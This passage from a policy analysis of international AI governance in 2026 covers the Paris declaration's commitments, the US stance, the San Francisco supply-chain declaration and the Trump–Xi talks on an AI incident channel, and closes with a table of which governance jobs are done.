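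Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He proposed enforcing existing European law and American laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is probably right that an agreement would take years. But European law, like the middle powers' market rules, has little effect on models that companies never sell in Europe. Governments can also enforce the laws they have while negotiating new ones.

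### The Paris declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026, and some of them signed a joint declaration. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had signed the September call. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

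ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out who promised what.

- Companies will publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, build in ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
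- Both will work on a common framework for evaluation, publish results that aren't sensitive in a shared public collection, improve early warning of serious incidents and study a permanent way of cooperating on them.

The public collection of test results could be the most useful of these for countries without their own institute. The whistleblower channels would also give inspectors some of the evidence they could use soonest.

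The companies also agreed to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The main national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is the American government, which relies largely on voluntary measures. In September, six companies, including these two, had signed an accord with the White House that has no formal means of enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Until the American government sets stricter standards, this part of the Paris declaration adds little.

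The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration had no means of enforcement. That criticism is fair, though specific public promises do give employees and journalists a standard to hold a company to.

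The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their governments were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and has spoken of brokering a global agreement.

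### What the United States refuses and what it signs

ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The United States did endorse that summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations, but the declaration is voluntary.

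The American government is more willing to sign agreements about AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed to protect the technologies and infrastructure that advanced AI needs, reduce their dependence on any one supplier and set up working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join.

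With the Netherlands, the San Francisco Declaration would bring together several of the governments needed for any plan to control AI through its hardware, although it is not a safety agreement. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the September call, which suggests they see no conflict between securing their chips and wanting verification.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, so an agreement between them could do more than all the declarations above. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House says the two leaders agreed to use the term.

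| Meeting | In writing | Only in remarks or posts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | White House: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is"; Xi wanted it always under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | Chinese account: the two countries should keep AI under human control | Trump: some joint guardrails are needed; US Treasury secretary: humans must take part in military decisions made with AI |

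Even the written column contains no text that both governments signed. The September commitments come from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the fact sheet. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports Trump's remark, which he made in a post before the summit. He added that China held the same position.

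For November, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement on military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, the White House said in writing that President Biden and Xi both wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

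The incident channel is the most practical result, but according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments haven't announced when it will open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Governments have settled such details quickly before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, IAEA members adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. It covers accidents whose radiation could affect another country and lists what the government must report, including the time, place and likely cause.

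### Which jobs are done

| Job | Who does it for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing states in | China, with training and technology through WAICO | Any reward for accepting safety rules, or any cost for refusing them |
| Settling the facts | The UN panel; national institutes that test models | A right to see what companies don't publish |
| Writing the rules | The Council of Europe on human rights; the EU and some governments at home | Common rules for training and releasing frontier models |
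| Sharing technology | Mostly China | Access to the leading American models on agreed terms |
| Inspecting | The British and American institutes, by invitation | Any international inspector |
| Enforcing | The EU, with fines; the United States, with export controls | Any international procedure |

There are no inspectors partly because they would have little to check. No government has yet made another government the kind of promise found in the NPT about how its companies may train frontier models.

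Only powerful governments can enforce AI rules beyond their borders, and some already do. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test the models of any developer that sells in Europe, demand documents and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considers the Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. European fines and American export controls affect companies and users abroad, whose governments have no vote on either.

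Governments seem closest to cooperating on incident reports. The September call, the Paris declaration and the channel between Washington and Beijing all provide a way to share them, and in October about 400 scientists asked for an international register. A country gives up much less by reporting an incident than by admitting inspectors, and a warning can help a rival protect its own systems. But none of the three texts defines which incidents a government would have to report.
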